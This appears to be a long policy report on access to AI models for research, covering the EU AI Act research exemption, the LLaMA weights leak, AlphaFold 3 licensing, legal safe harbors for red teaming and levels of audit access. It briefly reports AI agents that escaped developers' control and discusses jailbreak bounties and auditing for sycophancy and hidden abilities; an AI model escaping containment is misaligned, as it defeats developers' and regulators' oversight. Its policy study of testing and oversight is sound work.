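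Even if OpenAI and Anthropic are right about the exemption, other European law still applies to them, because Article 2(8) requires research and testing to comply with it. The EU's product liability rules may apply, for example. Soares reports Gori's point that these rules let a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. It is unclear whether an AI developer could just say that it never wanted the escape, or would have to show what it did to prevent it.

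The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. By October it had sent both companies formal requests for information, having found the documents they volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

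On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a spokesperson would say only that officials were "currently assessing" the replies. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That would let it pursue the companies over what they did before the agents escaped, without arguing that an escape counts as a product launch. It would still have to explain why the research exemption does not cover internal research.

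## Model weights licensed for non-commercial research: LLaMA and AlphaFold 3

A developer that shares a model's weights can write its own research exemption into the license. Meta did this in February 2023 with LLaMA, a language model, and Google DeepMind did it in November 2024 with AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of biological molecules. Both companies let approved researchers download the weights and forbade commercial use. LLaMA's weights leaked within about a week. AlphaFold 3's restrictions have been more effective, but by the time Google DeepMind released the weights, other teams were already publishing substitutes that businesses could use.

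### LLaMA's release and leak

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Few people outside the large companies could study how a strong language model works internally, and Meta argued that this held back work on bias, toxicity and misinformation. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta promised access "on a case-by-case basis" to academics, people at government and civil society organizations, and industry research laboratories. A company's scientists could therefore qualify, provided they didn't use the model commercially.

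Meta wrote that it had chosen a non-commercial license for LLaMA "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". But businesses with lawyers were more likely to obey the license than fraudsters were, as with OpenAI's agreement for sharing GPT-2.

On March 3, someone posted a link to download LLaMA's weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. CyberScoop reported that the link "quickly proliferated across the internet". It used BitTorrent, which lets downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Someone also asked Meta to add the link to the model's official GitHub page.

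A leak was always likely because a single recipient could cause one. Suppose each approved researcher has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the file on, independently of the others. The chance that none of *n* researchers does so is 0.999^*n*, which is about 90% for 100 researchers, about 37% for 1,000, and less than 1% for 5,000. The number of people Meta had approved by March 3 isn't public, but Meta later said it had received more than 100,000 requests for LLaMA.

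A stricter test for real research might not have done much to prevent the LLaMA leak. The leaker was anonymous and could easily have been a genuine researcher who thought everyone should have the model. Meta checked whether applicants did research, but preventing a leak depended on whether they would keep the weights to themselves.

### Takedown notices and new models

Meta did not deny the leak. It told reporters that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but that its strategy still balanced responsibility and openness, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Meta also started sending takedown requests to sites that hosted copies.

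Meta sent one of these notices to GitHub on March 20. Meta (2023) complained about a single repository, llama-dl, which helped people download the weights, and alleged that most copies of it also infringed its rights. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories, but this did not affect the torrents.

By then people were running LLaMA at home. Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, published llama.cpp, free software that stores each weight less precisely so that the smaller versions fit on a laptop. In mid-March, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, which they made by further training the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers generated with an OpenAI model. Generating the examples and training the model cost under $600 in total. A team from several American universities followed with Vicuna, trained on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared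 online.

The non-commercial license did influence these teams. Stanford limited Alpaca to academic research, citing LLaMA's license as one reason. The Vicuna team at first published only the differences between its weights and Meta's, which users had to add to their own copy of LLaMA. This kept the team from redistributing Meta's weights, although anyone with the leaked copy could reconstruct Vicuna in minutes.

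Businesses that wanted a similar model without legal risk had a reason to pay for a replacement. The AI start-up Together ran RedPajama, a project that rebuilt LLaMA's training data from public sources as a basis for models with freer licenses. The Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates released Falcon, which some American experts considered better than LLaMA. So the license delayed law-abiding businesses by a few months and probably had little effect on anyone else.

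### The senators' letter

In June 2023 US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak of LLaMA's weights (US Senate, 2023). They called the leak predictable and accused Meta of making no meaningful assessment of the risk beforehand. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, what it had done to keep the weights from spreading, and whether it had considered an API or a "sandbox", in which researchers would use the model on Meta's systems.

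The senators' questions were better than the evidence they cited. One of their examples of misuse, people using LLaMA to write Tinder messages, was trivial. Another was Alpaca, a university research project of the kind Meta had meant to encourage, though Stanford had taken down its public demonstration because it gave false and troubling answers. The senators also pointed out that LLaMA would write a note from a fake son asking for money, while ChatGPT refused. That was a fair comparison of the two products, but researchers studying how to make a model refuse may need one that doesn't yet do so.

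Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but he told his staff that Meta remained committed to an "open science-based approach". Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, told VentureBeat that he did not consider the release an unacceptable risk. He said that the largest closed models were several times bigger, and that LLaMA's release hardly changed how fast such models spread, given that Falcon was available. He preferred to regulate how people use a technology rather than who can have it. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worried that such letters could intimidate companies into restricting open models even without a new law.

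Manning was probably right about LLaMA, which was weak by today's standards. His argument depends on comparable models being available, so it would not apply to a developer well ahead of everyone else. The senators' suggestion of a sandbox also deserved a proper answer. A sandbox would have served researchers who only wanted to measure bias in the model's output, and Meta could have reserved the weights for the smaller group who needed to alter them.

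### From research license to commercial license

Meta instead allowed commercial use of LLaMA's successor. VentureBeat reported the plan in June 2023, and Llama 2 came out on July 18. Anyone could download it after filling in a short form and accepting the license, and most businesses could use it for free.

The Llama 2 license no longer required users to be researchers, but it had two main commercial limits. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out needed separate permission from Meta, and nobody could use Llama 2's output to improve other large language models. The first limit affected only a handful of companies, most of them Meta's rivals. Both limits make sense as ways to protect Meta's business. Meta relaxed the second with Llama 3.1 in 2024, letting developers train other models on Llama's output if they put "Llama" at the start of the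 new model's name. Soon afterwards, Meta withheld the license for its Llama models that could process images from people and companies based in the European Union, because of uncertainty about European regulation.

Meta put its safety rules in a separate acceptable use policy, which banned military use, among other things. In November 2024 Reuters reported that six Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on an early version of Llama. They described it as a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Meta replied that the army's use was unauthorized. It also said that one outdated American model hardly mattered, given how much China was investing in AI.

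Meta had reason to play down the case, since the team had trained ChatBIT on only about 100,000 military dialogues and Reuters could not confirm how well it worked. But the episode shows that an acceptable use policy can do little to stop a foreign army. US export regulations do not cover published weights, so only Meta's policy prohibited the use, and Meta had no realistic way to enforce it in China. A research-only rule would also have been a weak defense, because ChatBIT's makers worked at research institutes and published a paper, which would satisfy many of the tests for a bona fide researcher. A few days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it was allowing US defense agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

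By 2026 Meta was keeping its best models on its own servers. It launched Muse Spark that April without releasing the weights, and offered outside access only to selected partners in a "private preview". Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made Muse Spark more proprietary than the models Meta's competitors sell. In August Meta released a family of small open models, Muse Glimmer, and an essay in which Zuckerberg argued that a few companies should not control powerful AI. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, suggests that Meta may also have been trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of its rivals'.

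Two Meta releases in October give researchers no special status. *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the company's most capable models, which customers can use through Meta's API and its coding product. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary. Three days after launching Muse Wonder, Meta published the weights of a weaker model, Muse Spark Open. Its license has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model without paying, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). A university lab can download Muse Spark Open, as a business can, but it has to be a customer to use Muse Wonder.

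### AlphaFold 3 as a restricted server

Proteins are long chains that fold into complicated shapes, which largely determine what they do. AlphaFold 2 could predict those shapes well enough to change how biologists work, and DeepMind published its code and weights. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit with DNA, RNA and small molecules. Most drugs are small molecules that work by attaching to a protein, so these predictions are valuable to drug companies. DeepMind built the model with its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs.

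*Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper on May 8, 2024. This time DeepMind withheld the code and the weights and offered a web server for non-commercial research. Users could make ten predictions a day. They could choose only from a limited set of small molecules, so they couldn't test a new drug candidate.

Under its own policy, *Nature* asks authors to make their code available to readers "without undue qualifications", but it had not obtained the AlphaFold 3 code even for the paper's reviewers. One reviewer, Roland Dunbrack, a structural biologist at Fox Chase Cancer Center, asked for the code repeatedly without getting it. He and nine colleagues complained in a letter to the journal, quoted at length in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*. They argued that nobody could check the paper's central claim about new drug-like molecules, because the server did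 not allow those predictions. *Nature* had accepted pseudocode, an outline of the program in ordinary language and symbols, which Dunbrack and his colleagues said would take months to turn into working code.

More than 1,000 people had signed the letter by May 28. Soon after it appeared, Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of AI science, promised on social media that academics would be able to download AlphaFold 3 within six months. DeepMind kept the promise on November 11, when it published the code and began accepting requests for the weights.

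### The request form and the terms

The first page of Google DeepMind's request form for the AlphaFold 3 weights asks for the applicant's name, country of residence, work email address and Google account. It also asks for the name and country of the applicant's non-commercial organization, and a web page confirming that the organization exists. Google decides "at its sole discretion" and aims to answer within two or three business days. This speed suggests that Google checks applicants' affiliations more than it studies their research.

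Google counts universities, non-profit organizations, research institutes, and educational, journalism and government bodies as non-commercial. A newspaper could therefore apply, but a biotech start-up with three scientists could not. The application form also requires the name of an organization, which an unaffiliated biologist would not have.

Researchers who get the weights accept several limits:

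- They may not use the weights or the model's output in connection with any commercial activity, including research on behalf of a company.
- They may not use the output to train a similar model for predicting the structure of biological molecules.
- They may not publish the weights or share them outside their organization.
- They may publish predictions, but must say that further use is subject to Google's terms for output.

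Google's terms also come with a policy against dangerous, illegal or malicious use. The code has a separate, standard Creative Commons license, which also forbids commercial use.

Each applicant's copy of the weights contains an identifier tied to her request, and Google keeps records of who downloaded the file and when. If a copy appears on 4chan, Google can probably tell whose it was. This should make an honest but careless researcher more careful. A determined leaker could try to find and remove the identifier, for example by comparing two people's copies.

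Universities interpret the sharing rules differently. In its guide *AlphaFold 3*, Monash University tells users of its computing cluster to get their own weights from Google, so that each user understands the legal limits. The University of Hong Kong has a similar rule. At Iowa State University, a user reads the terms, ticks a box and joins an access list for a shared installation. The terms allow sharing within an organization, so Iowa State's approach looks permissible. But it lets a university office decide who gets the model, possibly without ever looking at the project.

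### When a university works with a company

The AlphaFold 3 terms clearly allow a university biochemist with a government grant to use the model to study an enzyme and publish what she finds. If a drug company hires her lab to predict how its compound attaches to that enzyme, she can't use the model, because she would be doing research on the company's behalf.

Much university research falls between these two cases. If the company instead gives her lab an unrestricted donation and asks for nothing in return, she probably isn't working on its behalf, though the money is a reason to ask a lawyer. If the company joins the project as a partner, contributes its compounds and hopes to develop whatever works, the ban on use "in connection with any commercial activities" seems to apply even if she receives no money. Monash University recommends legal advice to anyone whose project "has, or may have,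 commercial interests", which includes a lot of medical research.

If the biochemist's government-funded work leads to a promising drug and she starts a company, the company can't use her AlphaFold 3 predictions, even though she made them legitimately. A university that wants to license a patent based on them has a similar difficulty. Start-ups and patent licenses are ordinary outcomes of such research, because US law has encouraged universities to commercialize federally funded inventions since 1980.

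Google tries to attach its terms to the predictions themselves, so that they also bind people who never applied for the weights. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*, which impose nearly identical limits on a later model that analyzes DNA, define "Output Derivatives" to include even descriptions "substantially derived from Output". A paragraph in a journal article about a predicted shape could fall under that definition.

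Such terms probably do not bind a drug company's chemist who reads the article, because she has signed nothing and copyright does not protect the facts about nature that a correct prediction describes. A cautious company may still avoid using the prediction, since running a different model is cheaper than a lawsuit.

### Commercial interest or biosecurity

In May 2024, Kohli explained the restrictions to *Nature*'s news team by saying that DeepMind had to balance access for scientists against "not compromising Isomorphic’s ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) also quotes this remark. Asked that month about the missing code, Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor in chief, told Retraction Watch that the journal considers many factors, including "the potential implications for biosecurity".

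Johnson (2024), in *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source*, found no statement in which DeepMind itself gave biosecurity as a reason for limiting access to AlphaFold 3. Biosecurity was a reasonable concern, since a model that predicts how molecules attach to human proteins might help someone design a toxin as well as a medicine. DeepMind had consulted 50 experts about the model's capabilities and risks. Johnson compared AlphaFold 3 with AlphaMissense, a DeepMind model that estimates whether a genetic mutation is harmful. DeepMind said it was withholding part of AlphaMissense to prevent unsafe uses, and it published the code so that others could check the method.

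The terms fit Kohli's explanation much better. They exclude a vaccine company even if it has excellent security, but set no security requirements for a university lab. Government bodies count as non-commercial, which on a literal reading includes military laboratories. Researchers may publish as many predictions as they like. The rule against training similar models protects the product from competitors, and someone mainly worried about toxins would be unlikely to prioritize it.

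AlphaFold 3's access restrictions may have some safety benefit. Google can turn down any applicant without explanation, and may refuse people or countries it considers a risk. Requiring an institutional affiliation also keeps out anonymous users. The server's restrictions on small molecules could have hindered someone designing a poison as well as a drug company, though DeepMind gave Isomorphic's business as the reason for them. But within days of withholding the model in May, DeepMind promised academics a download, so biosecurity was probably not the main reason for withholding it.

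Protecting Isomorphic was a legitimate aim, and Johnson accepts that a company may decide how to release a model it makes. DeepMind could have published nothing. He criticizes *Nature* for giving the paper the authority of peer review without letting the reviewers test the program. Skipper's explanation made this worse because readers could easily mistake a commercial restriction for a safety measure.

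### Rebuilt models

The AlphaFold 3 paper described the method in enough detail for other teams to rebuild it. Those teams also had the most important training data, since biologists have deposited experimentally measured structures in the public Protein Data Bank for decades. Maginative's *Google DeepMind Makes AlphaFold 3 Open Source for Academia* mentions that Baidu and ByteDance had developed similar models by November 2024. Baidu limited its version, HelixFold3, to non-commercial use, but several other similar models are now free for businesses.

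| Model | Builder | First release | Current license |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, a US start-up | September 2024 | Apache 2.0 |
| Protenix | ByteDance, the owner of TikTok | November 2024 | Apache 2.0 |
| Boltz-1 | Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology | November 2024 | MIT |
| Boltz-2 | The Boltz team and Recursion, a drug company | June 2025 | MIT |
| OpenFold3 (preview) | OpenFold, a consortium of academic labs and companies | October 2025 | Apache 2.0 |

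The Apache and MIT licenses let anyone use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notices. Chai-1 and Protenix began with non-commercial licenses on their weights, but their developers later removed that restriction. A non-commercial license on a model protects very little once businesses can get a good, similar model for free.

Chai Discovery offered its model through a website four months after the AlphaFold 3 paper and allowed commercial drug discovery there from the start. Boltz-1 followed in mid-November, within a week of Google's release of the AlphaFold 3 code. So the restriction gave Isomorphic perhaps four to six months in which other companies had no close substitute. Rebuilding the model took months, as predicted in the letter to *Nature*.

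The substitutes for AlphaFold 3 differ in accuracy and in what they can predict. Chai Discovery reported that Chai-1 had a 77% success rate on a standard test of how well models place small molecules against proteins, effectively the same as AlphaFold 3's 76%. The Boltz-1 team also reported accuracy close to AlphaFold 3's, but the OpenFold team said its 2025 preview did not yet match AlphaFold 3 on most kinds of molecule. Boltz-2 also estimates how strongly a drug candidate binds to its target, which AlphaFold 3 doesn't do.

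The restriction on AlphaFold 3 now matters little to a company that needs good predictions. The biochemist with a start-up can repeat her work in Boltz-2 and use the results however she likes. The license still matters to university labs that have built their methods around AlphaFold 3, and in cases where AlphaFold 3 is still more accurate. The restriction has lost most of any biosecurity benefit it had, because nobody vets the people who download reproductions such as Boltz-2.

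In February 2026, Isomorphic described a newer drug design system that it said was far more accurate than AlphaFold 3 on difficult cases, but it did not release the system.

### What a license can do once the weights are out

A license is an agreement, so it binds the people who accept it. If a researcher signs Meta's or Google's terms and breaks them, the developer can sue her for breach of contract or refuse her the next model. The developer needs some other right to act against someone who downloads a leaked copy without agreeing to the terms. The obvious candidate is copyright, which Meta relied on in its notice to GitHub.

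It is unclear whether copyright covers model weights. US copyright law requires a human author, but an automatic training process sets the numbers in a model. A developer can argue that its engineers chose the data, the design and the training method, but those choices may not make them the authors of the resulting numbers. Meta did not have to settle this question to get GitHub to comply with its takedown request. US law protects a hosting company from liability if it promptly removes material after a notice, so the company has good reason to comply without first deciding whether the copyright claim is valid.

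Even a valid license is hard to enforce against private use. If a drug company secretly ran AlphaFold 3 on its own computers, Google would have little chance of finding out. The company's risk comes later, when it has to explain the source of a discovery to a buyer, a patent office or a court. Large companies mostly obey because they worry about that risk. Criminals and foreign armies don't worry about it, so these licenses do more to protect revenue than to prevent misuse.

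A developer that hosts its model can enforce limits itself instead of relying on users' promises. DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 server rejected predictions for unlisted molecules and limited each user to ten predictions a day. DeepMind later raised the daily limit to 20 for all users at once. After the LLaMA leak, The Decoder contrasted LLaMA with GPT-3, whose output OpenAI could still filter.

But the server's limits kept Dunbrack and his colleagues from properly testing the paper's claims, which required the weights. Google now offers access to both the server and the weights. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold Server* is still free for non-commercial research and, unlike the weights, doesn't require users to belong to an institution. An independent biologist who can't get the weights can still use the server, within its daily limit and its list of permitted molecules.

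## Researchers who test the models themselves

Most biologists who use AlphaFold 3 want to learn about proteins, but Roland Dunbrack and the other scientists who complained to *Nature* wanted to learn about the model itself. Studying a model, including what it can do and whether its safeguards work, is research on a model, as distinct from research with a model, which uses it to study something else.

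Most of the seats, discounts and vetted tiers that developers offer are for research that uses a model as a tool. Studying the model itself can require a researcher to do things that the developer forbids. For example, a sociologist who wants to know how often a chatbot will write abuse about a religious minority has to ask it for abuse many times and in different ways. The developer's usage policy bans such requests, and its monitoring system may receive much the same text from her as from a bigot. A more thorough study makes her account look more like one the developer should close.

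### What the terms of service forbid

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, compared the policies of seven developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. "Red teaming" means acting as an attacker or abuser to find out what a system does wrong. The developers' terms prohibited much of the testing that had already exposed flaws in their models, and allowed the developers to close the account of anyone who did it. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement. The study found evidence of an appeals process at only three companies.

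Several developers promised not to sue people who reported security flaws, but these promises covered traditional problems such as unauthorized access to accounts. They did not protect a tester who got a model to write hate speech. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, an image-generation company, had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney did so most often. Without warning or explanation, it repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist who had shown that its model reproduced copyrighted images. Its terms included this warning to users who knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money as a result: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

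This evidence shows that suspensions happen but not how common they are. Southen is one of the paper's authors, and the paper withholds details of most other cases to protect the researchers. Longpre and colleagues also acknowledge that their informal survey missed people who were too worried to start testing, and that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. Still, the worry seems to affect what people study. Some testers chose milder subjects, and many worked on Meta's Llama 2 because they could run it on their own computers, without an account that a company could close.

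### Good faith in US computer law

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. It allows prosecutions and private lawsuits. If a website's terms determine what counts as authorized, a tester who breaks them could be violating the Act.

In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must:

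- access the computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw;
- work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public;
- use what they learn primarily to promote the security or safety of that kind of device or service, or of its users.

Under the policy, prosecutors consider what people do and why, and don't require a degree or an employer. Calling something research is not a "free pass", and the department gives the example of someone who finds flaws in order to extort a device's owner. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime specialists before bringing any charge under the Act.

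The sociologist's study is about abuse rather than a security flaw, so it doesn't clearly fit this definition. HackerOne (2025), which runs programs that pay outsiders for reporting flaws in companies' software, asked for the policy to explicitly cover good-faith AI testing for non-security harms. The sociologist's risk of prosecution is still probably small, because under the policy, violating an access restriction in terms of service is not enough by itself to justify federal charges.

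A lawsuit is a more realistic risk, since the policy binds only federal prosecutors. The Supreme Court made such suits harder to win in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which held that people with legitimate access do not break the Act by using it for an improper purpose. The court left open whether a contract alone can limit that access, and a developer can still sue for breach of contract. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to get its evidence.

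Copyright law also complicates this research. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing the digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. One exemption covers good-faith security research and defines it in nearly the same words as the Justice Department does. But the researcher must work on a device she has lawfully acquired, or on a computer system whose owner or operator has authorized the work. She can therefore take apart the software on a phone she bought. A hosted AI model runs on the developer's computers, so she would need the developer's permission, which outside testers usually lack.

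### The 2024 decision on AI testing

Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new exemption that would let researchers bypass access controls on generative AI platforms to study bias, and share their methods and findings (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). Supporters, including several of the academics who wrote the safe harbor paper, wanted it to cover "trustworthiness" research more broadly, including tests for sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), an industry group among the supporters, argued that unclear legal protection was likely to discourage such research.

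NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that the Copyright Office must consult, supported the researchers. According to HackerOne, the Justice Department also backed an exemption for people testing models for bias. Opponents replied that the petitioners had not shown the testing would be noninfringing.

Under the standard in the Federal Register (2024), supporters had to show that section 1201's ban on bypassing locks would more likely than not hinder lawful uses over the next three years. The Register, Shira Perlmutter, concluded that they had not, and the Librarian rejected the exemption in October 2024. Perlmutter accepted that the research was important but found that the problems supporters described "arise from third-party control of online platforms", not from section 1201 (quoted in Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*). She thought Congress or another agency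 might be better placed to act. Ritti (2024), in *US Copyright Office adds three classes of temporary exemptions*, quotes the Copyright Office calling section 1201 "ill-suited to address fundamental policy issues with new technologies".

Her reasoning is hard to fault, because an exemption from copyright law will not reopen an artist's account that Midjourney has closed. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that, although the office rejected the exemption, it clarified at the Hacking Policy Council's suggestion that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. Many testers therefore never needed the exemption, although a court could still disagree.

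According to the US Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. The exemption for security research should therefore last until October 2030. Supporters of new exemptions in this round must submit their first evidence by December 7, 2026.

### Legal and technical safe harbors

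US law leaves developers in control of their own platforms, so Longpre and colleagues asked them to limit that control voluntarily. They proposed two commitments that would cover tests for security flaws and for any behavior that a usage policy forbids.

Under the legal safe harbor, a developer would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who followed its published rules, and would waive any terms that prohibited their research. The researchers would have to test only the systems covered by the rules, avoid disrupting the service, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days. A researcher who came across someone else's private data would have to stop, report it and delete her copies. If a dispute arose, the developer would not be the only one to judge her conduct afterwards.

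A promise not to sue doesn't prevent account suspensions, so the researchers also proposed a technical safe harbor. A developer would try not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research and would restore any that it suspended by mistake. Relying on conduct alone is harder here, because an automated system may suspend an account long before anyone reviews the tester's behavior. Longpre and colleagues suggest two solutions. The developer could let universities, non-profits or a public body approve testers in advance and give them traceable access keys, with the approving organization responsible for any misuse. Or it could keep control of admissions but offer a transparent appeal process, ideally with independent reviewers.

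Independent approval would address the conflict of interest that arises when a company chooses its own critics. Meta had already let the University of Michigan act as an intermediary for research on its social media data. But as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, a developer could undermine the arrangement by picking only a few friendly partners.

Neither commitment would protect anyone from prosecution. Some images are illegal to generate even for a test, and only a government can make an exception.

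In a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and a larger group examined how flaws are reported. A flaw in one company's model often exists in its competitors' models too, so a tester who tells only one company leaves the others exposed. The paper calls for standard flaw reports, for developers to accept reports about more than security, and for a coordinating center that would pass each report to everyone the flaw affects.

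### Bad actors who call themselves researchers

Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals could not claim these protections, because a safe harbor covers only people who obey the law and the disclosure rules. It would not protect someone who steals data or keeps a flaw secret to exploit it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly rejects blanket immunity and would require protected parties to show that they met specified conditions.

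This is a good answer as far as lawsuits are concerned. Like a non-commercial license, the threat of a suit mostly deters honest people, so a developer that gives up that threat loses little protection.

Following disclosure rules is less convincing evidence that a tester is a bona fide researcher when the model's output is itself dangerous. A tester might get a model to explain how to make a virus more transmissible, report the flaw the same afternoon and publish nothing for 90 days. She would have followed every rule, but she would still have the explanation, and her conduct would not show whether she had lied about her motives.

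Protecting accounts from suspension also has a drawback, because suspension can stop misuse while it is happening. If a developer exempts a tester's account, anyone who steals the access key may be exempt too. Traceable keys would help the developer identify the account's owner, but possibly too late to stop the misuse.

A conduct test therefore suits research on bias, hate speech or copyright, where one more bad answer from a model does little damage. For biology and the most serious kinds of hacking, the case for vetting testers in advance is strong. An independent body could vet them just as well as the developer could.

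### What developers have adopted

After reading an early draft of the safe harbor paper, OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

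In January, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbor for good-faith AI research, which companies can adopt to authorize testing of their systems. It extends a 2022 version for conventional security research, which Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* describes as widely adopted. HackerOne has a commercial interest in more testing, but a shared text spares researchers from interpreting a different policy for every company. The same month, *Frontier AI Auditing* urged leading developers to publish explicit testing permissions and promise not to retaliate against researchers, which suggests that many had not done so.

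The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to take legal or retaliatory action against independent outside evaluators for testing their models or publishing what they find. The evaluators must follow rules similar to those in the safe harbor proposal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. The promise seems to cover evaluators to whom a company has given access, not everyone with an account.

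### Who chooses the testers

In researcher access programs, the developer chooses among applicants. Those accepted typically get free or subsidized use of a model, and sometimes deeper access. Longpre and colleagues complained that these programs often didn't tell applicants they had been rejected, and that many researchers believed it helped to know someone at the company.

Developers also commission tests. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI selects a network of outside red teamers through applications and then chooses among them for each job. Some members may work only five to ten hours a year. Members get permission to test, but OpenAI decides what they test.

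Bug bounties pay people for the flaws they find. Those for ordinary software are often open to anyone, but developers tend to restrict the ones that test a model's most sensitive safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could get ChatGPT's agent to answer ten restricted biology and chemistry questions. It chose participants by invitation and application and required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Independent researchers can also apply to developers' vetted cybersecurity programs, but those are mainly for using a model to find flaws in other software.

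Government institutes hire their own testers, which makes the testers more independent. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain still rely largely on voluntary agreements, so the developer decides whether to give them access. Independent evaluators also choose their own staff but depend on the developer for access. They include Apollo Research and METR, a California non-profit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own.

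A developer can have leverage over what evaluators publish. METR disclosed that its 2025 report on GPT-5 needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff because OpenAI had shared confidential information for the evaluation. If a sponsor had such a veto over a university lab's paper, the lab could lose the fundamental research exclusion under US export law.

Under the EU code, developers should use independent outside evaluators but can generally choose them. The AI Act itself goes further by letting the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. That comes closest to the Digital Services Act's system of vetted researchers, in which a regulator can overrule a platform. However, the experts work for the Commission, so an academic with her own research question cannot use this route to demand access.

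### What an auditor needs to see

A tester with permission to study a model may still miss a great deal if they can see only its answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish several kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

| Access | What the auditor can do |
| --- | --- |
| Black-box | Send inputs and read the outputs |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words |
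| De facto white-box | Run any analysis on the model through the developer's systems, without being able to copy the weights |
| White-box | Inspect the whole model, including its weights, and retrain it |
| Outside-the-box | Read background material, such as code, training data and the results of the developer's own tests |

Auditors with black-box access can show that a model has a failure by finding an example, but they can't show that it doesn't, because nobody can try every possible input. They also can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter, which might be easier to remove. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

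Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor who suspects that a chatbot panders to people's politics can compare its answers to conservatives and liberals, but she might choose the wrong questions. With access to the model's internal activity, she could check it for any trace of the user's politics. If there is none, the model has no basis for pandering, so this would be stronger evidence than any number of balanced answers, though the methods for reading internal activity are still imperfect.

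Retraining a copy of the model can show whether it still has dangerous abilities that its safety training only hid, which matters if the weights might leak. Researchers with access to the training data can find problems that are hard to see in a model's answers. In 2023 David Thiel of Stanford was able to find child abuse material among the images that LAION-5B linked to because LAION had published the dataset.

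Developers reasonably worry that auditors could leak the weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that an auditor could develop her tests on a mock model and then submit them for the developer to run on the real one, much as Shevlane had suggested for analysis tools. Or she could work at the developer's offices under a confidentiality agreement. On-site inspection has a precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. These precautions don't eliminate the risk, because some kinds of internal data would let a skilled auditor reconstruct the weights without receiving the file.

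*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Such access works on any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access, and tests how the system would behave in use. This is compatible with what Casper and colleagues say. The sociologist studying abusive answers may need only black-box access, while someone trying to establish that a model has no hidden ability to help with weapons needs much deeper access.

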